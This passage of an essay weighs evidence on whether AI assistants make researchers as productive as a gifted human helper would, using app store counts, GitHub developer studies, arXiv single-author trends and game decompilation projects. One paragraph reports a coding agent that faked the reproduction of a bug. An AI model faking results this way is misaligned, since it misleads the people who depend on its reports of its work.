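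AI had also helped settle two mathematical problems for which Wentworth and his collaborator had offered prizes about a year earlier. Both concerned *natural latents*, part of a theory of how different observers might arrive at the same concepts. An outsider, Grisha Pochuev, used AI to find a counterexample to one of the conjectures. Wentworth valued it at $300 of the $500 on offer, because a counterexample earned less than a proof under the prize terms. His collaborator solved the other problem, proving that if a natural latent involving chance exists, so does one without it. AI wrote the whole proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

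Doubters had asked for this kind of result. Pochuev, an independent researcher, solved a problem that specialists had posed but not solved, and credited AI and Lean with making such contributions possible. Still, these were two problems in a small field, and nobody knows how far Pochuev would have got without AI.

Wentworth also praised the models for specific uses, namely coding experiments and finding proofs. His experiments were mostly short and separate, with results he could plot, so he could usually tell from a graph whether the code was wrong. Lean checked the proofs. He thought the models found them largely by trying an enormous number of approaches, which works when a computer can reject the failures. By contrast, he called the model's interpretations of results and suggestions for next steps "mostly useless". A gifted helper who wrote flawless code but had nothing useful to say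 about the results would be a disappointment.

People who think assistants will soon match a gifted helper can point to the trend. In about two years, Wentworth went from finding AI almost useless for new work to relying on it every day. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) describes an even faster change. Language models were still "interesting toys" for serious mathematics in the summer of 2025, and a few months later many people could hardly imagine working without them. Judgement might improve in the same way, but the change Wentworth described was in work that he or a computer could check, and his opinion of the model's research suggestions had barely moved.

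### A single comparison misleads

Both sides so far assume that an assistant as able as a gifted person would help its user get a lot more done. Gwern questioned this in his 2024 essay *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*. He suggested that anyone who struggles to find a use for AI ask whether they could hand the task to a person who worked for free. If they couldn't, the problem can't be that the AI is less intelligent than a person.

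His own example was a short essay on why cats suddenly bite people stroking them. He valued the finished essay at about $100 and thought suggestions from several models had contributed less than 5% of that. The models had the relevant facts and could have elaborated on his idea, but they had not read his notes, could not imitate his style and could not put the text in the right place on his website. He did those things himself, which left little for the models to do.

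A human assistant working by email would have had the same trouble. Gwern was spending about $50 a month on AI and could not think how to spend $1,000. He would have paid $100 to type a single sentence about cats and get back a finished draft in his own style, and he had about ten such ideas a month. He thought the models could probably do this already if someone reorganised his whole way of working around them. He concluded that someone's failure to get much value from AI is only weak evidence that the AI lacks ability.

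Many people have never had an assistant of any kind and would not know what to ask a brilliant collaborator for. This is a problem for the argument from missing results, which assumes that they would do far more with one. It is equally a problem for anyone who defends AI by blaming its users. If a researcher could not make use of a gifted person either, an AI assistant might match that person only because both add next to nothing.

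Gwern's imaginary human is at a disadvantage, however, because he describes the test as using a general intelligence with amnesia, by email. A real gifted helper would sit down with the researcher, read the notes and know the style by the second month. Some of the other obstacles have since disappeared, because today's agents can work directly in a user's files instead of through a chat window. If those obstacles mattered most in 2024, researchers should have gained a lot when they went away.

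#### Uneven abilities

Another reason to distrust the comparison is that assistants combine strengths and faults that rarely occur together in a person. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a coding agent that faked the reproduction of a bug. That would get a human employee fired, but Luu still wanted a thousand more such agents. One act of dishonesty by a person would cast doubt on everything else they had done, whereas Luu can design around the agent's fault because the agent costs little and he can check its work.

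Whether an AI assistant or a gifted person helps more can therefore depend on the project. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher who analyses large public data sets gets 2.5 times as much done with an AI assistant and 2 times as much with a gifted helper. Another researcher, who interviews retired miners, gets 1.2 times as much done with an AI assistant and 1.8 times as much with a gifted helper, who can travel, win people's trust and notice when someone changes the subject.

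Even so, the question is meaningful. Employers often choose between candidates with very different strengths by asking who would do more for the work at hand. Value uplift lets us compare an assistant with a gifted helper in the same way, one researcher at a time. We can then average over researchers, as long as we also report how widely the results vary.

#### Organisations and the pace of change

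Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain why capable AI might have limited effects for some time. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they call the technology transformative. But they think how soon it has its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Two of them made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

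Drug research is their main example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the discussion should also cover how institutions could make testing faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in companies. Suppose a piece of work needs a day each from an analyst, a programmer and a tester. If AI makes the programmer five times as fast but does not speed up the other two, the company finishes no more work than before. Someone who looked only at the company's output would conclude that the AI was useless.

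This explains little about people who work alone. A lone programmer or theorist has no analyst to wait for and no department to persuade, and can adopt a new way of working in an afternoon. If organisations were the main obstacle, gains should appear first among people like this, so the doubters have good reason to keep asking about solo projects. Even so, lone researchers depend on journals, archives, laboratories and ethics committees, which don't get faster just because a researcher works faster.

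A slow ethics committee would delay a project just as much if the researcher's helper were a gifted person instead of an AI. Such delays can explain why AI has not transformed a field, but they don't show whether a gifted person would have done better.

### Where the views part

People disagree partly about whether output has surged, and the answer seems to depend on the field. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration for security flaws in software, some acceleration for mathematical results and no dramatic change for optimisations. Doubters and enthusiasts could both find support in these results. The paper covers only public discoveries, so it would miss any that AI companies have kept to themselves.

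They disagree less than one might expect about the size of the gain. In March 2025, the forum questioner guessed a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.3 for programmers. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at AI companies at about 1.4 at the start of 2026. In July O'Bryant conceded that AI might double what he could do as a programmer, and in October dynomight estimated a gain of about 50% in mathematics. The later figures are within the 1.4 to 3.2 range for a gifted helper, mostly near the bottom.

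These are personal estimates, and Judge's experience shows how far off such estimates can be. Some also measure the gain in speed, which tends to be larger than the gain in value. But they show that the argument has often been about the wrong number, a tenfold gain. A gifted person would not make most researchers ten times as productive either, so evidence against a tenfold gain is not evidence that AI helps less than a gifted person would.

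People also disagree about what limits the gain. dynomight reports that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but that coming up with ideas for theorems, organising the results and understanding them still take time. dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome in a plane ten times as fast, where the traveller still has to get to the airport and wait to board. dynomight also suspects that the old way of working is part of the problem, since people who suddenly had almost free batteries would find new uses for them as well as replacing their old ones.

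The three views lead to different predictions. If assistants aren't good enough, a better model should raise output even when nothing else changes. If habits and organisations are the main limit, a better model should do little for people who work as they always have, and much more for those who start afresh. If O'Bryant is right that models have already passed the most important threshold, newer ones should bring smaller gains to both groups.

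The last disagreement is over research judgement, meaning skill at choosing questions, designing informative experiments and telling good ideas from bad. Smith thinks AI is about as good as people at this and that its other strengths make up the difference. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

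Judgement also seems to be what researchers miss most when they lose a good colleague, going by Oettl's study of immunologists. An assistant that offers only technical help could still add a great deal, because it is available all day and costs little. But it would be most useful to people who already have good questions. Wentworth and his collaborator, for example, had worked out which two conjectures were worth a prize before AI helped anyone settle them.

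## Whether one-person software has surged

If AI assistants help as much as a brilliant collaborator would, the extra output should have appeared first in software, because one person can finish and publish an app alone and app stores make new apps fairly easy to count.

### New apps and new code

The Information, using estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that new releases in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they reached 235,800, 84% more than a year earlier.

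*Vibe coding* means describing a program to an AI tool in ordinary language and letting the tool write it. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives Sensor Tower's figure for the first half of 2026 as about 560,000, double the year before. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 324,000 for the second, so the rise was still accelerating.

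Another firm, Appfigures, keeps its own count. Its yearly totals, from Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*, are close to Sensor Tower's. (The Sensor Tower figure for 2024 follows from the firm's growth rates.)

| New App Store apps | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | – |
| 2020 | – | 491,000 |
| 2022 | 420,000 | 434,000 |
| 2023 | – | 424,000 |
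| 2024 | 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 560,000 | – |

The two firms' estimates differ. For the first quarter of 2026, Appfigures found growth of 60% rather than 84%, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026). MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it can collect. Apple said it was processing more than 200,000 submissions a week, according to AppleInsider's *vibe coding significantly boosted app store review submissions in 2025*. That is about 11 times the rate of new apps in early 2026, presumably because most submissions are updates or second attempts, so it doesn't help much in checking the growth rates. But both firms found that the number of new apps was low for years and then rose steeply.

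Judge's charts fairly described early 2025, when there was no surge, but the claim that people aren't publishing more software is now out of date. The App Store count was already climbing when he published the charts in September 2025, and The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that new apps in December 2025 were up 60% on the previous December.

The surge looks less dramatic next to 2016, when developers released 890,000 apps without coding agents. If the second half of 2026 only matches the first, the year's total will be about 1.12 million, 26% above that record. The number of new apps depends on how attractive making them seems as well as how hard it is, and app-making seemed very attractive in 2016.

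The Decoder also cautions that the timing could be a coincidence. But activity on GitHub, the website where programmers most often store and share code, changed at about the same time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) charts the monthly numbers of new repositories and merged pull requests for public projects on GitHub. A repository normally holds the files and history of a single project, and a merged pull request is a proposed change that a project has accepted.

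Both totals grew roughly in a straight line from 2019 to 2024, then accelerated sharply around early 2025. Merged pull requests rose further above their old trend than new repositories did. Over the same period, the share of public code changes signed by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from zero to more than 5%. AI's true share must be higher, because developers also use many other agents and often submit AI-written code under their own names.

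### What happened to developers who adopted AI

These totals don't show whether AI helped each developer do more or just attracted more people to programming. To find out, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used its coding assistant, Copilot.

They compared three generations of tools. *Autocomplete*, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. *Interactive agents*, from early 2025, carry out a request across many files while the developer watches and approves. *Autonomous agents*, which followed a few months later, work on a task independently and return a finished pull request.

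People often pick up new tools when they are starting a burst of work, so comparing developers before and after they adopted a tool would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool but had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They compared the adopter's output with what the other developer produced in that earlier year, because some developers in the adopter's own year were probably using AI without leaving any public trace. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial excitement had worn off.

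Several checks suggest that the method works:

- Before adoption, the output of the two groups followed the same trend.
- The same method found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features.
- For Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging programs, it found a lasting rise of 23% in *commits*, the sets of changes that developers save as they work. Docker may really help people, so 23% is about the most that bias could explain. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%.
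- Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain held steady for months and then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A burst of enthusiasm at the start could not explain that.

It is therefore hard to dismiss the large effect on coding. But the gain shrank at each step from writing code to publishing software:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
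|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the separate gains. With all three kinds of tool, developers made about 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The table has no figure for autonomous agents' effect on releases because those agents could not publish releases themselves.

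AI tends to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines, but that can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues think this happened because each later stage depends on human work, such as reviewing code, for which AI's output is a poor substitute (they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25).

A gain of 1.3 is just below the range of 1.4 to 3.2 for a full-time gifted helper. This is only weak evidence that the AI tools of 2025 helped less than such a person would, because releases are a poor measure of value. A release on GitHub is a numbered version of a program, and it may be just an update to an existing one. A developer who published 13 small updates instead of 10 would count as having gained 30%, even if users barely noticed the difference.

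The figures also average each person's percentage gain, so people who did very little before count as much as people who did a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter gained 62%. The average gain was 109%, but weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits. An established researcher who already produces a lot might likewise gain less than the average.

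For one-person projects, a bigger problem is that the release figure leaves out newcomers. It covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, about 14,000 of the 121,000 people in the study who adopted agents.

Newcomers may explain much of the gap between the two sets of figures. If every existing app developer released 30% more apps, the number of new apps in the App Store would rise by 30%, not double. The rest of the increase would have to come from new developers, existing developers who moved into phone apps, or better tools. Better tools probably matter too, since Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted agents by December 2025 and followed their work only until March 2026.

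In 2025, Claude Code's users published 29% more releases, while the estimated increases for users of Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may have been better, or its users may have been more skilled.

### More apps, but not more use

Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, had never made a phone app before 2026. According to The Star, he spent five weeks building a prototype of a news reader with AI and two more preparing it for the App Store. The app has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. His second app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week. It has had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000.

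Few new apps do as well as his second one. Demirer and colleagues tracked new releases in four large software stores up to May 2026:

- Apple's App Store had 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026.
- Google Play, the main store for Android phones, had been shrinking for years. New apps fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000.
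- The Chrome Web Store, which offers add-ons for Google's web browser, went from about 5,000 new ones a month in 2023 to about 13,000. The increase began in 2024, before coding agents were common, perhaps because add-ons are simple enough for earlier AI tools to have helped.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no acceleration at all.

They then added up how much people used each month's new apps in the first three months after release. They counted ratings for Apple's store, which doesn't publish download figures, and installations for Google Play and Chrome. Despite the extra apps, total use did not rise in any of these stores. It was roughly stable for Apple and Android apps and continued an earlier decline for Chrome add-ons.

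More of the new apps also had almost no users. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome add-ons with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The number of new apps that found a modest audience had probably still grown slightly by December 2025. Because the share of Apple apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the total number of new apps had to rise by half to keep the number reaching ten ratings the same. New apps were up 60% that month. Most of the extra apps seem not to have reached ten ratings.

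The ten-rating threshold is also fairly demanding, because most people never rate an app. Pérez's news reader would miss the threshold if fewer than 1 in 130 of the people who downloaded it left a rating. An app that is very useful to 200 beekeepers could easily miss it too.

#### Poor apps, or apps that nobody finds

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat usage but can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that the extra apps aren't very good. AI made it easier to write the code, but developers still had to test the app, polish it and work out what people wanted. TechSpot (2026) describes complaints about bad copies of established apps and apps that endanger privacy or don't do what they advertise. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, told the New York Times that vibe-coded apps are things "somebody might use once".

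If this explanation is right, it counts against the idea that AI helps as much as a gifted person would. A gifted helper would do some of the testing and polishing, and might have asked at the start whether users needed another habit tracker.

But the average app could also have become worse because more beginners are making apps. When publishing an app takes a week instead of a year, people go ahead with ideas they would once have dropped. Experienced developers could be making better apps than before while beginners lower the average. In that case, the decline would show little about how much AI helps someone who already has a good idea, which is the more relevant case for research.

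The other explanation is that good new apps are going unnoticed. People have limited time for their phones, and only a few apps can appear at the top of a search. Total App Store downloads grew by just 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, but they might not have grown much faster even if every new app had been excellent. In this case, developers could be producing much more of value without raising the usage figures. A brilliant human programmer's app would have faced the same competition, so flat usage would not show that AI was less helpful than that person.

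Time should help to show whether the apps are poor or users are just slow to discover good ones. Good apps released in early 2026 should keep gaining users well after their first three months, while the few people who try poor ones should soon delete them. Demirer and colleagues found no sign in the app stores of the benefit that AI-written books brought to Amazon readers. Research they cite found that these books lowered average quality, but readers still benefited because many niche titles each found a small audience.

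### What the counts leave out

None of these counts records how many people made each app. TechSpot attributes the current boom mainly to people with little or no coding experience, which would suggest many one-person projects, but Pérez is a professional engineer. Still, one person could make the kinds of app that are on the rise. In Appfigures' data for the first quarter of 2026, utilities moved up within the five most common categories for new apps, and productivity apps entered the top five.

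The counts also miss software that people never publish. Demirer and colleagues had no data on programs that companies build for their own use, and nearly all their GitHub data came from public projects. When they checked their method against internal records for one autonomous agent, they found that the method had identified only 24% of the agent's users.

This is a serious gap for research, because a program that an ecologist writes to clean bird counts would probably never reach an app store or GitHub. App store data can show that one person can now publish more software, but it gives very little information about how much researchers benefit from software.

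### Rebuilding games and copying office programs

Most new apps are small, but hobbyists who reconstruct old video games now have some far more ambitious projects to show.

A finished game consists of machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. *Decompiling* a game means working backwards to source code, the readable instructions that programmers write. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* explains that in *matching* decompilation, the new source code has to produce machine code identical to the original. People do this to run old games on new machines, modify them, find tricks for finishing them faster, or preserve code that might otherwise disappear.

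Reverse engineering a video game used to be extremely slow. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, as saying that a moderately sized game took several active contributors years. The administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced on 15 October 2026 that the site was closing. AI had made the work so much easier that Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading, and the sense of community had gone. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that other groups have given up too.

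The most impressive project is probably Maurice Heumann's. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026), he describes working part-time for three months, directing AI agents to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. He wanted an accurate, stable and complete version. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that 83% of its functions (the small units that make up a program) now match the original exactly.

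Heumann thanks three helpers by name, as well as other members of the community, so this was not quite a one-person project. It also required more AI use than an ordinary subscription allows. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price for input text, 500 billion tokens would cost $4 million. Heumann presumably paid far less, because AI companies give large discounts for repeated input, but few researchers could use AI on that scale.

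A smaller project may be more typical. Gambiconf's article describes how its author, a hobbyist, used Claude Code to match 51% of *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, but only after a year of studying the subject and building tools for it.

For this kind of work, AI now seems to help more than a gifted person would. If a game takes a team of volunteers several years, one more volunteer, however brilliant, might save them about a year, but would be very unlikely to do most of the work in three months.

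But decompilation suits AI unusually well. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* stresses that the original program provides an answer to check against, and covers similar efforts with *GoldenEye*, *Halo*, Photoshop and the software on bank mainframes. An agent can write a function, compare the result with the original, and try again until the two match, without needing anyone to judge its work. It also doesn't have to decide what the game should be like or whether it is fun, because the game's developers did that long ago.

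When people skip the strict check, the results are often worse. Encounter complained that opportunists had rushed to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games that other people were still carefully decompiling. Encounter also thought that AI could speed up the careful work considerably, but only with the right guidance and people reviewing the code.

People have also started copying large commercial programs. In October 2026, Koebler reported that mostly functional AI-written clones of Microsoft Office and Adobe's design programs had appeared within a few days. The originals cost hundreds of dollars a year, and big companies have been developing them for decades. In size, these clones are the kind of software the doubters said was missing.

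They are weaker evidence of ambitious original work. Newman's second company spent months deciding what its product was for. Someone who clones a spreadsheet program can skip this step, because Microsoft has already found out what people want from a spreadsheet. The closest equivalent in research is repeating a published study, since a researcher with a new question has no earlier result to check the answer against.

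## Whether people working alone now produce more research and more companies

Papers and companies are about as easy to count as apps, and it usually takes several people to write a paper or start a company. If AI assistants can do the work of some of those people, more papers should have a single author and more companies should have a single founder.

### Papers with one author

Scientists have been working in larger and larger teams for decades. On arXiv, a website where researchers post *preprints* (papers that journals have not yet reviewed), the share of papers with one author fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, according to Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*. Then it began to rise, slowly at first:

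| Share of arXiv papers with one author | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| April–June | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| July–September | 11.1% | 17.0% |

The latest single-author share is about the same as in 2017 or 2018. By early 2026 it had risen in all eight of arXiv's subject areas, so growth in fields where people tend to work alone doesn't explain the rise. Nor do coauthors added after posting, because 99.88% of the papers that had one author in April 2022 still had one four years later.

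Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, compared trends in solo authorship before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using over 300 million works in 26 fields, 126 million of them peer-reviewed. The decline in the share of solo-authored works slowed or reversed in 23 of the fields, but the share started rising in only 11.

The change was largest in engineering, at 2.5 percentage points a year, but that figure is misleading. It falls to 0.65 when only journals and conferences that the database covered throughout are counted, and individual engineers were hardly any more likely to publish alone. Business came next, followed by mathematics, decision sciences, psychology and computer science, all at about 1.7 to 1.9 points. There was no change in chemistry or in physics and astronomy, and in the arts and humanities the decline got slightly steeper. Matsui's explanation is that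 AI can replace a coauthor who writes code or runs the statistics more easily than one who operates a laboratory instrument.

The rebound also appeared among people who had never published alone, and it was strongest among those with the fewest papers. The solo authors stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint work. Their papers covered a 23% narrower range of subjects than co-authored papers, and solo papers in general shifted slightly towards computational topics. This looks like people using AI for the routine parts of work they already understood, rather than taking on the much more ambitious work that the doubters are asking for.

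Matsui does not claim that AI caused any of this. ChatGPT reached every field at once, so there is no unaffected group of scientists to compare with, and pandemic-era publishing was fading at about the same time. The pandemic is probably not the whole explanation, since solo authorship in mathematics rose strongly without having dipped first. Matsui also did not measure the papers' quality and could not rule out that some came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

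The share of arXiv papers with a single author kept falling for two years after ChatGPT appeared, and rose steeply only in 2026, once coding agents had become reliable. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) tracked four fields month by month, excluding papers also listed under computer science. It used experimental particle physics as a comparison because papers in that field mostly report measurements by large collaborations.

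| Field | Average solo share, January 2022 – November 2025 | Solo share, September 2026 | Growth in solo papers | Growth in joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.8% | 37.7% | +70% | +33% |
| Condensed matter physics | 7.6% | 11.8% | +71% | +13% |
| Quantitative biology | 11.7% | 16.9% | +44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | +28% | +6% |

The growth columns compare January to September 2026 with the same months of 2025. Solo papers in experimental particle physics had fallen by 11% the year before, so part of their 28% rise is a recovery. Over the two years, they grew by 13%, compared with 30% for joint papers. In the other three fields, the solo share moved away from its previous level in the second half of 2025. That timing fits the arrival of agents much better than that of chatbots.

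But solo papers can become more common without anyone getting more done. Two colleagues who used to write two papers a year together might now write one each. Something like this may have happened in quantitative biology, where solo papers rose by 44% while the total fell by 3.4%. In mathematics, solo papers and the total both rose.

An AI takes none of the credit, which also gives researchers a reason to prefer it to a better human coauthor. A mathematician who replaces a coauthor with AI therefore shows that the AI is good enough to work with, but not that it helps as much as the coauthor did, let alone as much as a gifted one would.

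### The rise in the number of papers

In February 2026 Peter Woit, who writes a blog about physics and mathematics, checked whether AI agents had begun to flood high-energy theory, a branch of particle physics, with papers. ArXiv's search page returned 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, a rise of 53% (Woit, 2026, *Looks Like it is Happening…*). The figures for January and early February had risen by over 70%.

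A commenter, Jerry Ling, found the mistake. By default, the search dates each paper by its latest revision, so a 2020 paper corrected in December 2025 counts as a December 2025 paper. The most recent months always look unusually full because their papers have not yet been revised again and moved to a later date. By original submission date, the December figures were 815 and 855, a rise of 5%. Chang had a coding agent repeat the count back to 2018 and for other fields, which took about ten minutes. Chang's *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* concludes that the doubling "largely goes away".

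A smaller rise of about 13% remained for January and early February. Woit, who had by then corrected his post, thought a real rise would be unmistakable by the end of the year. The rise was real, and Contaldi found that high-energy theory submissions grew by 21.6% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, compared with 4.3% the year before.

Other fields grew far more. Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers across all subjects in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October.

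Before 2026, the growth of arXiv had come from research about AI. Papers outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate, so three years of chatbots had no visible effect on how many papers other fields produced. Since December 2025, the number of papers in those fields has been 17% above trend, and in mathematics 27% above. Contaldi found that the excess tended to be larger in fields where people can do all their work at a desk. The excess did not follow the use of coding agents, since mathematicians used a popular one the least in a survey from early 2026.

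It is hard to tell whether the extra mathematics papers came from an influx of outsiders or from existing mathematicians roughly doubling their output. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth between the two Septembers to a larger number of authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. However, few mathematicians post more than one paper in any month. If the same people had started finishing papers twice as often, more of them would have posted in any given September, and most of the growth would still have counted as extra authors.

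Contaldi's own paper is a small example of what one person can now do. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, with about 60 messages from Contaldi. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a working week, which makes the speed uplift about ten. But Contaldi is a physicist who describes the paper as an experiment in using an agent, and might not have done the work if it had taken a week. In that case, the value uplift was much smaller. Alsudais and Matsui also each worked alone, with help from Claude, on their papers about solo authorship.

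Journals have had a similar surge in submissions. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, a common submission system, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The previous year's growth was 17%. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers in the earlier quarter and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

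Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, points out that authors with hastily made papers would be expected to choose small, unselective journals, but researchers in growing fields might too. Part of the difference would also appear even if nobody changed their behaviour, because a journal that happened to have a quiet start to 2025 falls into the smallest group and then seems to have grown when it returns to normal.

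### Whether the extra papers are any good

Editors have been rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. Dahl reports 1.69 of these *desk rejections* for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. This suggests that the average submission got worse, although overworked editors might also have become stricter.

Carelessness has increased as well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference per 2,828 papers in 2023 and one per 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Even at the later rate, the great majority of papers contain no invented references, and a paper that does contain one can still have a sound result.

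*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how language models affect scientists' output. It searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints for statistical signs of AI-written text, then compared researchers' output before and after their first such abstract with that of similar researchers who had none. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. The largest increases, up to 89%, were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably had the most to gain from help with English.

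In their *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected to how the study dated AI adoption. It counted authors as adopters from the first month in which an AI detector flagged one of their abstracts. That month must contain a paper, while the month before can't contain a flagged one and is therefore more likely to contain no papers. As a result, output appears to jump at adoption even if AI has no effect. They replaced the detector with a meaningless rule that flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", and found about the same apparent rise in output.

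Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They found that the output of people flagged in 2023 rose 17% to 25% from early 2022 to early 2024, though without a comparison group. The rise was about 7% when they used a comparison group that included people who would adopt AI later. They regard that as a lower bound, since some of the comparison group were soon using AI too. They do not claim that AI caused either increase, because people choose when to start using it.

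An increase of 7% to 25% is well below 40%, the bottom of the range for a gifted helper. But the preprints date from before July 2024, when AI could help with writing and a little code, so the study provides little evidence about agents.

The original study also looked at quality, measured roughly by whether a paper was published in a journal or conference. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among papers with them. Elaborate prose used to suggest that the author had taken care, but it may now hide a weak result. This finding doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

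#### Who uses AI in the first place

A much larger figure comes from a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Castellacci and colleagues report its finding that scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations, while AI-assisted science covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. An early version, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), measures this range as the spread of a sample of papers on a map that places similar papers close together.

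The factor of three does not measure how much AI raises a scientist's output. Productive scientists tend to have more students, money and data, and so more opportunity to try a new method early. They also publish more papers, which gives them more chances to be counted as AI users. If AI had no effect on output, each paper had a one-in-ten chance of using it, and one such paper made someone an AI user, a scientist with 20 papers would have an 88% chance of being counted, compared with 19% for a scientist with two. AI users would still look far more productive than other scientists.

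Most of the study also concerns older kinds of AI, such as programs trained to recognise patterns in one type of scientific data, and its results for the language-model period were preliminary. The narrowing of topics makes sense for the older kinds because they need a lot of data and so draw people towards subjects that have it, whereas a language model can help with subjects that have little. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books and more recent work, which at least suggests wider reading.

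Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, offer more encouraging evidence on quality. They compared over a million papers and found that those using AI as a research method were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Again, most of these researchers were not asking an assistant for help, and those who took up AI may have been more inventive to begin with.

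No comparable measurement exists for the papers of 2026, so the best evidence is what specialists have noticed. Kevin Zhou, who tries to skim every new paper in a small part of particle physics, replied to Woit that he had not noticed the rise in volume but had noticed "a sharp decrease in interesting papers". His journal club was struggling to find papers worth discussing. In his experience, good physicists could use AI to write good papers because they gave it good problems and corrected it often, while others used it to produce dull papers.

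### Companies with one founder

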